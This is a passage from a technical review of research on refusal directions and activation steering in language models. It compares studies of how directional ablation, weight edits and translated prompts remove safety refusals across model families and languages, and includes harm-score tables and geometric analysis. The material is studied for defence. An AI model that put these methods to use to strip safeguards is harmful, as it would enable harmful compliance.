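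The broadest test is *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, in which Bhattarai and Alhanai used six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Of their 38 datasets, 26 concern personality and attitudes, five concern truthfulness and seven concern safety. They used half of each dataset to build the steering vector and measure separation, and the other half to measure steerability. Each combination of dataset and layer counted as one observation.

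They compared four measures: the SNR, the average alignment between individual pairs and the steering vector, manifold capacity, and intrinsic dimension. The alignment measure is similar to the one Braun and colleagues used. Manifold capacity reflects how few random dimensions are enough to keep the two clouds of activations linearly separable. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many coordinates are needed to describe the cloud of pair differences.

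| Measure | Pearson r, range over six models | Controlling for dataset, r / ρ | Controlling for layer, r / ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 / 0.56 | 0.74 / 0.72 |
| Mean alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 / 0.40 | 0.60 / 0.67 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 / 0.20 | 0.07 / −0.05 |

Here r measures how well a straight line fits, and ρ measures agreement between rankings. When data from all models were pooled, the SNR correlated with steerability at r = 0.76, accounting for about 58% of the variance in steerability.

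The controls separate two comparisons that the pooled figure mixes. Controlling for layer removes each layer's average and leaves mainly the comparison between behaviours, where the SNR predicts well (r = 0.74, ρ = 0.72). Controlling for dataset removes each behaviour's average and leaves mainly the comparison between layers. There r is still 0.74 but ρ falls to 0.56, so the SNR ranks layers less reliably than r suggests.

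Intrinsic dimension was a weak predictor of steerability throughout, and the sign of its correlation depended on the data. In all six models, r was negative for the personality datasets (−0.07 to −0.29) and positive for the safety datasets (0.40 to 0.62). The correlation nearly vanished after controlling for layer, and Bhattarai and Alhanai suspect that it mostly reflects how geometry changes with depth. These results give little support to the idea that behaviours with a lower-dimensional geometry are easier to steer.

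### A null result and a follow-up

Bas and Novak reached the opposite conclusion with their 50 behaviours. The gap between positive and negative examples did not predict how strongly the steered model showed the behaviour (r = −0.045, p = 0.756). Much of the disagreement probably comes from the measures, because Bas and Novak did not divide the gap by the spread within each class. When Bhattarai and Alhanai tried the undivided squared gap on their personality datasets, r was −0.03 in their 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.70 for the full SNR.

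That comparison is inconclusive because the studies also differ in other ways. Bas and Novak describe their gap in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores. Their outcome was not a slope but the average trait score under steering, including at strengths that wrecked the answers. They also graded free text instead of answer letters, which is closer to how a refusal would be judged.

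*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the correlation holds outside multiple choice, using three models and five behaviours, none of them refusal. In multiple choice, steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer. The relation between a layer's d′ and how well steering worked there largely held when the models wrote full answers. In multiple choice, an activation's position along the difference-in-means line also predicted whether steering had worked on that input, provided the behaviour had a high d′, but with free text this prediction was inconsistent across behaviours and models.

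Properties other than separation might predict how easily a model can be steered. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises work by Billa in which a model's sensitivity to small perturbations correlated at −0.706 with steering effectiveness across five model families.

### Why separation might predict steering

Bhattarai and Alhanai considered three explanations for their correlation. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Separation might reflect how few other features are active at once, how little the feature directions overlap, or how closely the difference in means matches the direction the model uses for the behaviour (feature recovery).

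Nobody knows the true direction in a real model, so they built artificial activations in which they did:

x = αv₀ + Σ βᵢvᵢ.

Here v₀ is the true direction, and its coefficient α is larger on average in one class than in the other. The remaining vᵢ are noise features, of which 20 to 120 are active at a time. The artificial spaces had 512 to 5,120 dimensions and up to 100 times as many features as dimensions. Each of the 6,000 runs used 400 pairs to calculate the difference in means and its cosine with v₀.

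The SNR correlated strongly with this cosine (ρ = 0.91), modestly with the number of active noise features (−0.33), and essentially not at all with the overlap between features (−0.01). When the structure of the space was held fixed, the median correlation between SNR and recovery was still 0.92. Bhattarai and Alhanai take this as support for the feature recovery explanation, in which steering works when the estimated vector is close to the true direction, and a high SNR indicates that it is.

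This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is a weaker test of it than the figure of 0.91 suggests. The noise features have the same distribution in both classes, so the true class means differ only along v₀, and the estimate can miss v₀ only because of sampling error. By the formula for the expected cosine, that error depends on the SNR and the number of examples. With the number of examples fixed at 400, a very high correlation is almost guaranteed. The experiment also doesn't have a model generate any answers, so it supports the claim that separation leads to a good estimate but doesn't test whether a good estimate leads to successful steering.

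Refusal data also differ from the artificial data because harmful and harmless prompts vary in topic and phrasing as well as harm, as the matched rewrites by Wang and colleagues showed. Averaging over more prompts does not remove these differences from the difference in means. Suppose the classes are 1 unit apart along the direction that controls refusal and 3 units apart along a perpendicular direction for topic. The difference in means then has length √10, and its cosine with the refusal direction is 1/√10, or about 0.32. If the spread is unchanged, the SNR is ten times what it would be without the topic difference. In this example, the topic difference makes the classes more separable even though it moves the difference in means away from the refusal direction.

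### From answer choices to refusals

None of the 38 datasets tests refusal. The seven safety datasets come from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test in which the model has to pick the safe answer over an unsafe one, in categories such as offensiveness, mental health and illegal activities. A model could do well on this test and still write malware on request. Within this group, the SNR correlated with steerability at 0.77 to 0.90, but with only seven datasets, much of that correlation probably comes from differences between layers.

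The activations also differ because both members of a multiple-choice pair share a question, so most of what the question contributes cancels out, whereas nothing cancels between harmful and harmless prompts. The answer format may also create some of the correlation. The researchers randomise the letters, so each class contains activations for both A and B. If a model represents the two letters very differently, both classes become more spread out and the SNR falls. If the model is also easier to steer towards one letter, as Tan and colleagues found, steering becomes less reliable. Separation and steerability would then fall together for a reason that doesn't apply to refusal.

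Directional ablation is also a different intervention from the one Braun studied. Braun expected the findings to extend to other methods that add a constant vector, but was uncertain about methods that use projections, as ablation does. A logit slope is continuous, whereas refusal is closer to a threshold, so a model that strongly favours refusal could have a steep slope and still refuse after substantial steering.

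A larger problem is that these correlations compare behaviours rather than models. Bhattarai and Alhanai calculated most of them within each model. Differences between models therefore can't explain those correlations, but the correlations also provide no information about such differences. If Tan and colleagues are right that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, comparing models on a single behaviour, such as refusal, removes most of the variation that separation has been shown to predict.

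Even if the same relation held across models, it could be hard to see. Suppose a correlation r holds over a wide range of separation, and the models under comparison vary only u times as much. If the relation is a straight line with constant scatter, the correlation among those models is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.76 and u = 0.2, r′ is about 0.23. Reliably detecting a correlation of that size would take around 150 models, so a study of ten or twenty could easily miss a real effect. The value of u is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it for refusal.

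Bhattarai and Alhanai describe their results as correlational and say that an unknown third variable might drive both separation and steerability. Braun similarly suggests that both could result from the model having a coherent linear representation of the behaviour. If so, making the activations overlap without changing how the model uses them might not protect the model. Testing this would mean shaping a model's representations during training and then trying to steer it. Braun considered such experiments infeasible because nobody can yet identify or control the true representation of a behaviour. Brugere and colleagues have since run a fairly close version by training models so that their activations overlap along the estimated refusal direction, although this training also changes other parts of the network.

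## Comparisons across model families, releases and languages

The correlations in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* are mostly between behaviours within one model, so they don't show whether the same edit removes more refusal from models in which refusal is more linearly separable.

Hardly any studies have tested whether linear separability predicts how easily refusal can be steered away across models. Several measure how much refusal different models lose when steered, and a few measure separability, but both are rarely measured on the same models. When they are, one of the two measurements barely varies between models.

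### The few studies with both measurements

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes closest to addressing this question, with chat models from three families. Removing a single direction cut the refusal rate from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3, from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5, and from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1. A linear probe was perfectly accurate in all three models, so its accuracy can't explain why Llama kept about half its refusals. It was also the wrong probe for this question, because it distinguished moral from neutral text rather than harmful from harmless requests.

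Reblitz-Richardson suggests another explanation, based on swapping parts of the activations between matched requests to find out which information affects refusal. In OLMo, refusal depended on a single harm signal and not on most of the model's moral content. In Llama, it depended on moral content more broadly, and a refusal with more inputs might survive the loss of one direction. But Qwen's refusals also seemed to depend on more than the harm signal, though the sample was too small to be sure, and Qwen lost all of them. With three models this is only a hypothesis, and the paper leaves it open.

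A more relevant measure of separation comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They used the silhouette score, which compares each activation's average distance to its own class, a, with its average distance to the other class, b:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The average of s is close to 1 for tight clusters that are far apart and close to 0 for clusters that overlap. On English prompts it was 0.50 in a Llama model, 0.39 in a Qwen model and 0.31 in a Gemma model. When Wang and colleagues ablated refusal directions estimated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts, compliance with harmful requests rose to around 90% or more in all three models, in every language in which the model normally refuses. Compliance hardly differed between the models even though separation differed considerably. Separation may not matter in this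 range, or the edit may have been strong enough to hide any difference.

| Study | Chat models | Separation | Effect of removing a direction | Why it can't settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reblitz-Richardson | 3 | Probe accuracy of 1.0 in each | 47% to 100% of refusals lost | Separation doesn't vary, and the probe detects moral content |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 | Silhouette of 0.31 to 0.50 | Nearly all refusals lost in each | The outcome hardly varies |
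| Brugere and colleagues | 8 | d′ and AUC for one model | Harm scores of 0.10 to 0.80 | Only one model has both measurements |
| Young | 10 | Not among the measures | Newer releases kept 1 point less to 37 points more refusal | No separation to compare |

### Eight undefended models

The largest set of comparable figures on removing refusal comes from the appendices of the paper by Brugere and colleagues. As a baseline for their defence, they attacked eight undefended chat models, using the same harmful requests and harm classifier throughout. The table shows harm scores, from 0 to 1, after three kinds of weight edit. The affine edit is the variant of ablation described earlier that adds back an offset.

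| Model | d′ before editing | Harm after plain ablation | Harm after affine edit | Harm after the strongest of four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | not reported | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B | not reported | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| OLMo-2-1B | not reported | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.40 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-13B | not reported | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
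| Mistral-7B | not reported | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | not reported | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

Harm after plain ablation varied eightfold across the eight models, a large difference that separability might explain. But separability was reported for only one model, so its correlation with harm can't be computed. Reporting AUC for all eight models would probably not have helped, because AUC tends to saturate on prompts like these. Measuring d′ in the other seven would take little compute, though with eight models only a rank correlation above about 0.74 would be statistically significant.

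The low scores of Phi-4 and Gemma don't show robustness, because the strongest edit raised both to about 0.85, slightly above Llama-3.2-1B. OLMo-2-13B was the most resistant to that edit, despite a middling score under plain ablation. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between scores under plain ablation and the strongest edit is only 0.41. It is 0.62 between plain ablation and the affine edit, even though both start from the same estimate. The order of models from fragile to robust depends on the edit, so a claim that separability predicts fragility has to specify which edit it covers.

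These results were also measured after an edit, and the tables give no harm scores for the models before any attack. The scores therefore don't show how much safety the edit removed, and some of the variation may have been there already.

### Older and newer releases

Comparing releases from the same developer removes some of the differences between model families. Young compared two pairs of Qwen releases and one pair each from Gemma, OLMo and Mistral. Every model had the same nominal search budget and the same cap on side effects. An automated judge then counted refusals among the replies to 972 held-out harmful prompts.

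Young predicted that the newer model in each pair would keep more refusal under every method. After direction-based removal, the change in retained refusal from the older to the newer model ranged from −1 to +37 percentage points. After an edit that instead fits new weights by optimisation, it ranged from −26 to +34. Much of this could be noise, because only the OLMo increase under direction-based removal was larger than the variation between runs under both ways Young modelled it.

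The Gemma result depended on the prompts. Across all 972 prompts, the newer Gemma kept more refusal than the older one after direction-based removal, but the increase came from malicious-code requests that Young compiled. On the public prompts, it kept less. Separability also depends on the prompts, so a study that measured separability on one set and refusal on another could easily find a relationship that neither set would show on its own, or miss a real one.

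Young cautions that the study compares kinds of edit and does not test theories about the geometry of refusal. A newer release can differ from its predecessor in training data, training method and architecture at once. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) surveyed 24 open models and found that susceptibility did not follow model size and was best predicted by the type of safety training and the architecture. Those two predictors are hard to separate from the developer, who often uses the same safety training and architecture for a whole family. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) links more varied refusal openings to less effective ablation attacks, so the wording of the training data may also matter.

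### Other explanations for differences between families

If someone measured d′ in 20 models and found that it correlated with lost refusals, several other differences between the models could explain the correlation. Such differences could also hide a real correlation.

**Baseline refusal.** As explained earlier, a drop in percentage points depends on how often the model refused to begin with. OLMo-3 started at 57.5% refusal in one of Reblitz-Richardson's tests and at 25% in another, and fell to zero in both. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, corrects for this by calculating the share of the original refusals that an edit removes:

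Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before),

where c is the rate of compliance with harmful requests. Δ is 1 in both OLMo tests. The correction becomes unstable when a model hardly refuses to begin with. If c_before is 0.92, a change of one percentage point in c_after moves Δ by 0.125.

**Normalisation layers.** The weight edit described earlier removes the component along r̂ from each block's output. In some models, however, a normalisation layer rescales that output and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain before it reaches the residual stream. Young points out that this can bring back part of the removed direction. For example, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), an edited output of (0.8, −0.6) has no component along r̂. Gains of 2 and 1 change the output to (1.6, −0.6), whose component along r̂ is 0.6 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

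Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 both normalise block outputs in this way, which might help explain why Gemma-2-2B scored only 0.12 after plain ablation. Wang and colleagues ablated the residual stream directly, where later gains can't undo the removal within the same block, and the Gemma 2 model they tested lost nearly all its refusals. The two studies used different model sizes, prompts and measures of success, so this comparison is only a hint. Phi-4 has no such layers and scored even lower, so its low score must have another cause. Measuring separability on the unedited model would not reveal this effect, because the leak only appears once someone edits the weights.

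**Expert routing.** A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many small networks, called experts. Hadetskyi and colleagues suggest that redundant experts can partly make up for an edit. In their survey, mixture-of-experts models were more resistant on average than models without experts, although the two groups overlapped substantially. Routing can't explain the eight scores above, since none of those models uses experts.

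**Compensation by later layers.** When researchers disable one part of a network, later parts sometimes compensate by changing their output, which restores some of the lost behaviour. If the edit covers every matrix that writes to the residual stream, later layers can't write the removed direction again (normalisation aside), but they could still trigger refusal through a different one. Young lists this as a possible reason for a newer release to keep more refusal, but did not measure it. Two models with the same d′ could differ in how much they compensate.

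A model can look resistant because the attacker estimated the refusal direction poorly and removed the wrong one. Brugere and colleagues estimated the direction in one undefended Llama-3.2-1B from activations at five different token positions. Harm after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.76 depending on the position, a spread about two-thirds as wide as the range across all eight models.

Separability should help with only one of these explanations, poor estimation, and only where the problem is sampling error. It can't show whether the researchers chose a bad position or prompts that differ in topic. The most useful comparison would use models with the same block design, measure d′ and Δ on the same prompts, and report refusal rates before and after the edit.

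### Languages as a comparison within one model

Translating the prompts can avoid many of these problems, because the weights, architecture and safety training stay the same while both separation and refusal vary between languages.

Wang and colleagues gave three models 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages and reported silhouette scores for five of the languages. The table shows compliance without any edit, followed by the silhouette score.

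| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% / 0.50 | 9.6% / 0.39 | 0.4% / 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% / 0.22 | 13.5% / 0.24 | 1.4% / 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% / 0.23 | 14.9% / 0.20 | 3.1% / 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% / 0.24 | 21.0% / 0.21 | 4.5% / 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% / 0.32 | 74.0% / 0.29 | 56.6% / 0.23 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that weak separation is a key reason why harmful prompts succeed in other languages. Their figures fully support this only in Gemma, where the order of the languages by silhouette score is exactly the reverse of their order by compliance. The rank correlation is −0.3 in Qwen and −0.1 in Llama, mainly because Yoruba has the second-highest silhouette score in both and by far the highest compliance. Without Yoruba, the correlations are −0.8 and −0.4, but these rest on only four languages. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's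 scores to its harmful prompts forming a compact cluster, which raises the silhouette score even though the cluster is poorly separated from the harmless one.

An intervention in the same paper gives stronger evidence that the position of a prompt's activation matters. The activations of harmful prompts that got past refusal lay between those of refused prompts and those of harmless ones. The researchers computed the vector from the average activation of refused prompts to that of successful ones. When they added this vector to the activations of refused prompts, 20–70% of those prompts got past refusal. Subtracting it from the activations of successful prompts made the models refuse nearly all of them.

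*Minionese* covers 18 languages and pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar length and structure to control for wording. It sorts the languages into four tiers by how much training data exists for them. In a Llama model, average compliance with translated harmful prompts rose from about 8% in the top tier to over 70% in the bottom two. Silhouette scores were high and stable in the top two tiers and fell from the third onwards in all three models tested. Swahili scored much lower than the rest of its tier, and two of the models complied with about 95% of harmful prompts in Swahili.

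Probe AUC, however, was at least 0.85 in the top three tiers, even in third-tier languages where harmful prompts often succeeded. Someone who looked only at AUC would have expected the models to refuse. *Minionese* proposes that the models represented the harm, but that their activations didn't extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

Ivanova also measured how refusal changed after ablation, using one Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters and estimating a separate refusal direction for each of four languages. The last two columns show Δ, the share of the original refusals that ablation removed.

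| Language | Compliance before | Silhouette | Δ, own direction | Δ, English direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | −1.30 | 0.81 |

Yoruba, which Ivanova included as a reference, had 61.5% compliance and a silhouette score of 0.085. Across the five languages, the rank correlation between silhouette score and compliance is −0.9, so here harmful prompts tended to succeed more often in languages with weaker separation.

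The column for each language's own direction supports the argument that separable refusal is easier to remove. The directions from the two well-separated languages removed nearly all refusals, while those from Tajik and Bashkir didn't work. Ablating the Bashkir direction raised the refusal rate in Bashkir from 12% to 28%. But the English direction removed most refusals in both Tajik and Bashkir. Poor separation in those languages gave very little protection, because an attacker could estimate the direction from English prompts.

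Ivanova suggests that the Tajik and Bashkir directions are too weak or noisy. Sampling noise is probably not the main problem, though. If both classes have the same total variance and distances between activations don't vary much, the silhouette score is roughly

s ≈ 1 − 1/√(1 + SNR).

A score of 0.046 then corresponds to an SNR of about 0.10. With 100 examples per class, the earlier formula for the accuracy of an estimated direction gives an expected cosine of about 0.95 with the true mean difference. Yet the Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with the English one at the layer where Ivanova compared them. This rough calculation suggests that the estimate was reasonably accurate but that the difference it measured had little to do with refusal. Ivanova found better alignment with English at other depths.

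Differences in comprehension can also confound comparisons between languages. A model trained on very little Bashkir may not understand the request, which would reduce both separation and refusal without one causing the other. Poor translations would do the same. Ivanova used machine translation and checked it with knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, none of which was a target language. A judge that counts every non-refusal as compliance will also count confused answers. In Belarusian, after the English direction was ablated, 99% of replies counted as compliance and 91% as successful attacks.

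### Weak separation against prompts and against edits

Wang and colleagues recommend increasing the separation between harmful and harmless prompts to make refusal more robust against attackers who can only write prompts. Brugere and colleagues train models to reduce that separation, with the aim of making refusal more robust against attackers who can edit the weights.

A simple threshold model shows why the attacker's method matters. Suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt's component along r̂, the direction that triggers refusal, is more than 2.7 standard deviations above the harmless average. If harmful prompts average 5.4, as in the undefended Llama-3.2-1B, the model refuses Φ(5.4 − 2.7), or about 99.7% of them. If an attacker lowers that average to 2 by translating or rewording the prompts, the weaker separation means the model refuses only Φ(2 − 2.7), or about 24%, with no change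 to its weights.

Suppose the harmless average is zero and the attacker ablates r̂. Every prompt's component along r̂ becomes zero, which is below the threshold, so the model refuses nothing, whether harmful prompts averaged 5.4 or 2 before the edit. Under these assumptions, weak separation can protect against this edit only by causing the attacker to misestimate r̂. The Tajik and Bashkir results show that this may give little protection when the attacker can still find the direction using other prompts.

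Overlap protects refusal only if the classes also overlap on any prompts the attacker might use and something other than the estimated direction triggers the refusals. Brugere and colleagues try to meet the second condition by penalising changes in the model's refusals while pushing the classes together, and the results for their defended models belong with those of similar training methods. A low d′ alone could therefore mean that the model fails to recognise harmful requests or that it refuses them through another mechanism. Its refusal rate before any edit helps to distinguish the two.

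## Why a perfect probe can miss the direction that controls refusal

A probe can use any difference between harmful and harmless prompts, even one that does not affect refusal, and the best linear classifier gives more weight to differences with little noise. A direction can therefore separate the two classes perfectly even if adding or removing it has almost no effect on refusal.

### An example with two axes

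Suppose each activation has two coordinates. The first depends on the prompt's topic, and later layers use the second to trigger a refusal. Activations average (0, 0) for harmless prompts and (1, 2) for harmful ones. Within each class, the coordinates vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the topic coordinate and 1 for the refusal coordinate. The topic coordinate may vary less because each set of prompts covers a narrow range of subjects.

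The mean difference is μ = (1, 2). The covariance matrix Σ has the variances 0.01 and 1 on its diagonal, so the whitened direction is

w = Σ⁻¹μ = (1/0.01, 2/1) = (100, 2).

This probe points almost exactly along the topic axis. Its d′ is √(1²/0.01 + 2²/1) = √104, or about 10.2, so its AUC is 1 to many decimal places.

Ablating w changes the gap between the class means to

μ′ = μ − w(wᵀμ)/(wᵀw).

Here wᵀμ = 100 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 104 and wᵀw = 100² + 2² = 10,004. Ablation subtracts 0.0104 × (100, 2), or about (1.04, 0.02), and leaves (−0.04, 1.98), so about 99% of the gap on the refusal axis remains. If the model refuses whenever the refusal coordinate is above 1, its refusal rate on harmful prompts falls only from 84.1% to 83.6%.

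Setting w to the mean difference μ gives μ′ = (0, 0), which removes the whole gap between the class means. The refusal coordinate then averages zero in both classes, with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the model refuses almost nothing. However, the mean difference is a much worse classifier than the whitened direction.

| Direction | d′ | AUC | Change in refusal coordinate per unit of steering | Refusal gap left after ablation |
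|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitened, (100, 2) | 10.2 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 99% |
| Mean difference, (1, 2) | 2.5 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0% |
| Refusal axis, (0, 1) | 2.0 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0% |

In this example, the better a direction detects harmful prompts, the worse it steers refusal. This depends on the two coordinates having different standard deviations. If both were 1, the whitened direction and the mean difference would be the same.

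If the harmful and harmless prompts were matched by topic, their means would be (0, 2) and (0, 0), and the AUC along the whitened direction would fall from 1.00 to 0.61. The probes in *False Sense of Security* that failed on harmless rewrites of harmful prompts may have relied on something like the topic axis. The difference in topic also skews the mean difference, (1, 2), a little. Ablating it on the matched prompts leaves a gap of (−0.8, 0.4), so 20% of the refusal gap remains.

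### Detecting, steering and removing

The example involves three uses of a direction, and each depends on different quantities. Suppose the later layers compute a refusal score aᵀh, where the vector a describes how strongly they respond to each coordinate. In the example, a = (0, 1). For a unit vector ŵ:

- Detecting: d′ = |ŵᵀμ| / √(ŵᵀΣŵ)
- Steering: change in the refusal score per unit added = aᵀŵ
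- Removing: share of the gap in refusal scores that ablation deletes = (aᵀŵ)(ŵᵀμ) / (aᵀμ)

The formula for detection doesn't contain a, so no measure of separability can show how strongly the later layers respond to a direction. The formula for removal contains both aᵀŵ and ŵᵀμ, so ablation works only if the later layers respond to the direction and the two classes differ along it.

When ŵ is the mean difference, the share removed is 100% whatever a is. This may partly explain why ablating a difference in means worked in so many models, since Arditi and colleagues didn't need to know what the later layers respond to. The 100% result holds only if the refusal score is roughly linear in the activation, and only for prompts whose average gap is μ.

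Steering along a direction can also work when ablating it fails. Suppose the example had a third coordinate with the same average in both classes, and the later layers added it to the refusal score. Raising it by 2 would make the average harmless prompt score as high as the average harmful one. Ablating it would leave the gap between those two averages unchanged, because the coordinate doesn't contribute to that gap.

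Successful steering shows that a direction is enough to change the behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Before treating a probe's direction as the one that controls refusal, researchers could ablate it and check whether refusals of new harmful prompts fall by more than chance. If they don't, the direction may be irrelevant, or the model may also refuse through other directions. Most studies that compare probes with interventions have tested only steering.

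### Between the best probe and the mean difference

The two-axis example uses invented numbers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the same trade-off in real activations, using a continuous family of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ.

A large λ gives the mean difference. As λ shrinks, the direction depends more on the spread within the classes and approaches the whitened direction if Σ has an inverse. Sadeghi and Becker measured λ in multiples of τ, the average variance per coordinate. In the two-axis example, τ is 0.505, and λ = τ gives the direction (1.94, 1.33). Its AUC is 0.99, and ablating it leaves 45% of the refusal gap.

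The experiments covered Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, the truthfulness of an answer and the sentiment of a review. Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so they compared all directions at strengths that caused the same amount of side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences.

Detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best at λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. When steering truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect.

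The best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions did in 59 of 60 cases, which covered ten depths, three models and two concepts. The researchers counted every direction that performed within one standard error of the top one as one of the best, so the two sets could have overlapped, but in 55 of the 60 cases they didn't.

Simple geometry explains much of this if we assume that a push changes behaviour only through its component along the mean difference. The directions at the probe end of the family had a cosine of just 0.25–0.46 with the mean difference. The limit on side effects allowed a push along them only 1.3–1.5 times as large as one along the mean difference, which was too little to make up for the low cosine. The steering effects predicted from the cosine and the allowed push size correlated at 0.91–1.00 with the measured effects.

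For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference. But when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering, that advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The finding that the best probe is not the best steering direction is much more robust than any claim about which direction steers best.

Neither concept is refusal. Sadeghi and Becker tested addition and rotation, but not ablation. Brugere and colleagues ablated the whitened direction in a safety-trained model while testing their defence.

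### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

In a model that refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones, "harmful" and "refused" are almost the same label. A probe that predicts one also predicts the other, so its accuracy can't show which signal it uses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) addressed this by studying the exceptions: harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

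They compared activations in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models at two token positions, the end of the user's request and the end of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting markers after the request. At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests the model refused and, separately, for harmless requests it answered. They then checked which average was more similar to the activations for harmful requests the model answered and for harmless requests it refused.

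At the end of the request, the exceptions mostly grouped by harmfulness, so harmful requests that the model answered still looked like other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, the exceptions grouped by whether the model refused. Two probes trained on the same prompts and labels could therefore detect different things if they read activations at different positions.

Zhao and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions averaged about 0.1. For comparison, the activations of refused requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction.

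Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. A refusal rate alone can't show whether the steered model treats the request as harmful or just refuses it.

To separate these possibilities, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so that judging a request harmful required an agreeable word instead of a refusing one. On harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answers from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No",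 but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

In their fine-tuning experiment, models trained on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers began to answer new harmful requests. Yet the harmfulness signal at the end of the request barely changed. A probe at that position would still have detected harmful requests after the models stopped refusing them, so its accuracy could not have revealed the change in safety behaviour.

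The harmfulness signal isn't always present when a model fails to refuse a harmful request. A classifier based on this signal, with no fine-tuning of the model, caught 94% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 answered, but only 59% of those that Llama 3 answered and 55% of those that Qwen2 answered. The models may not have represented the remaining requests as harmful.

Later work has also found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in other models. Reblitz-Richardson measured a d′ of 5.01 for harmfulness in GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, but the harmfulness direction had a cosine of only 0.16 with the refusal direction. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions differ most in the late layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a similar structure in five model families.

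*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual mixture-of-experts model. The change in activations that accompanied refusal had a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. This change grew steadily into the late layers, whereas separation by harm was weak and peaked in the middle of the network, at a d′ of 0.95. In that model, a probe for harm would perform best well before the layers where most of the refusal-related change occurs.

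The harmfulness signal can still influence refusal when the cosine is low, because later layers can convert a signal along one direction into a signal along another. This would explain why adding the harmfulness direction often causes refusals. The causal evidence is less consistent than the geometry. When Reblitz-Richardson steered along the harm direction, 33% of the judgements flipped in a Qwen model, but an apparent effect of 23% in a Llama model disappeared in a stricter test that compared the harm direction with a random direction of the same length.

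### Alignment with the model's output

Separability can also be high in layers where steering does nothing. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Jayadev Billa used tasks with one correct next token, such as continuing a list of weekdays. In a small Gemma model, a trained probe was over 93% accurate at every layer on all five kinds of task, but steering at early layers had no effect.

Steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate gave mixed results. On the sequence task, it raised the probability of the target token by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. On arithmetic, the increase was 0.113 out of a possible 0.130.

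Billa proposed measuring alignment with the model's output instead. A model's last step normalises the final activation and multiplies it by an output matrix, W_U, which gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Applying the same step to an earlier activation shows which token the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. Researchers call this the logit lens. Billa's measure is the share of prompts for which that early prediction is already correct:

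A_lin(ℓ) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[argmax(W_U · norm(hᵢ at layer ℓ)) = tᵢ],

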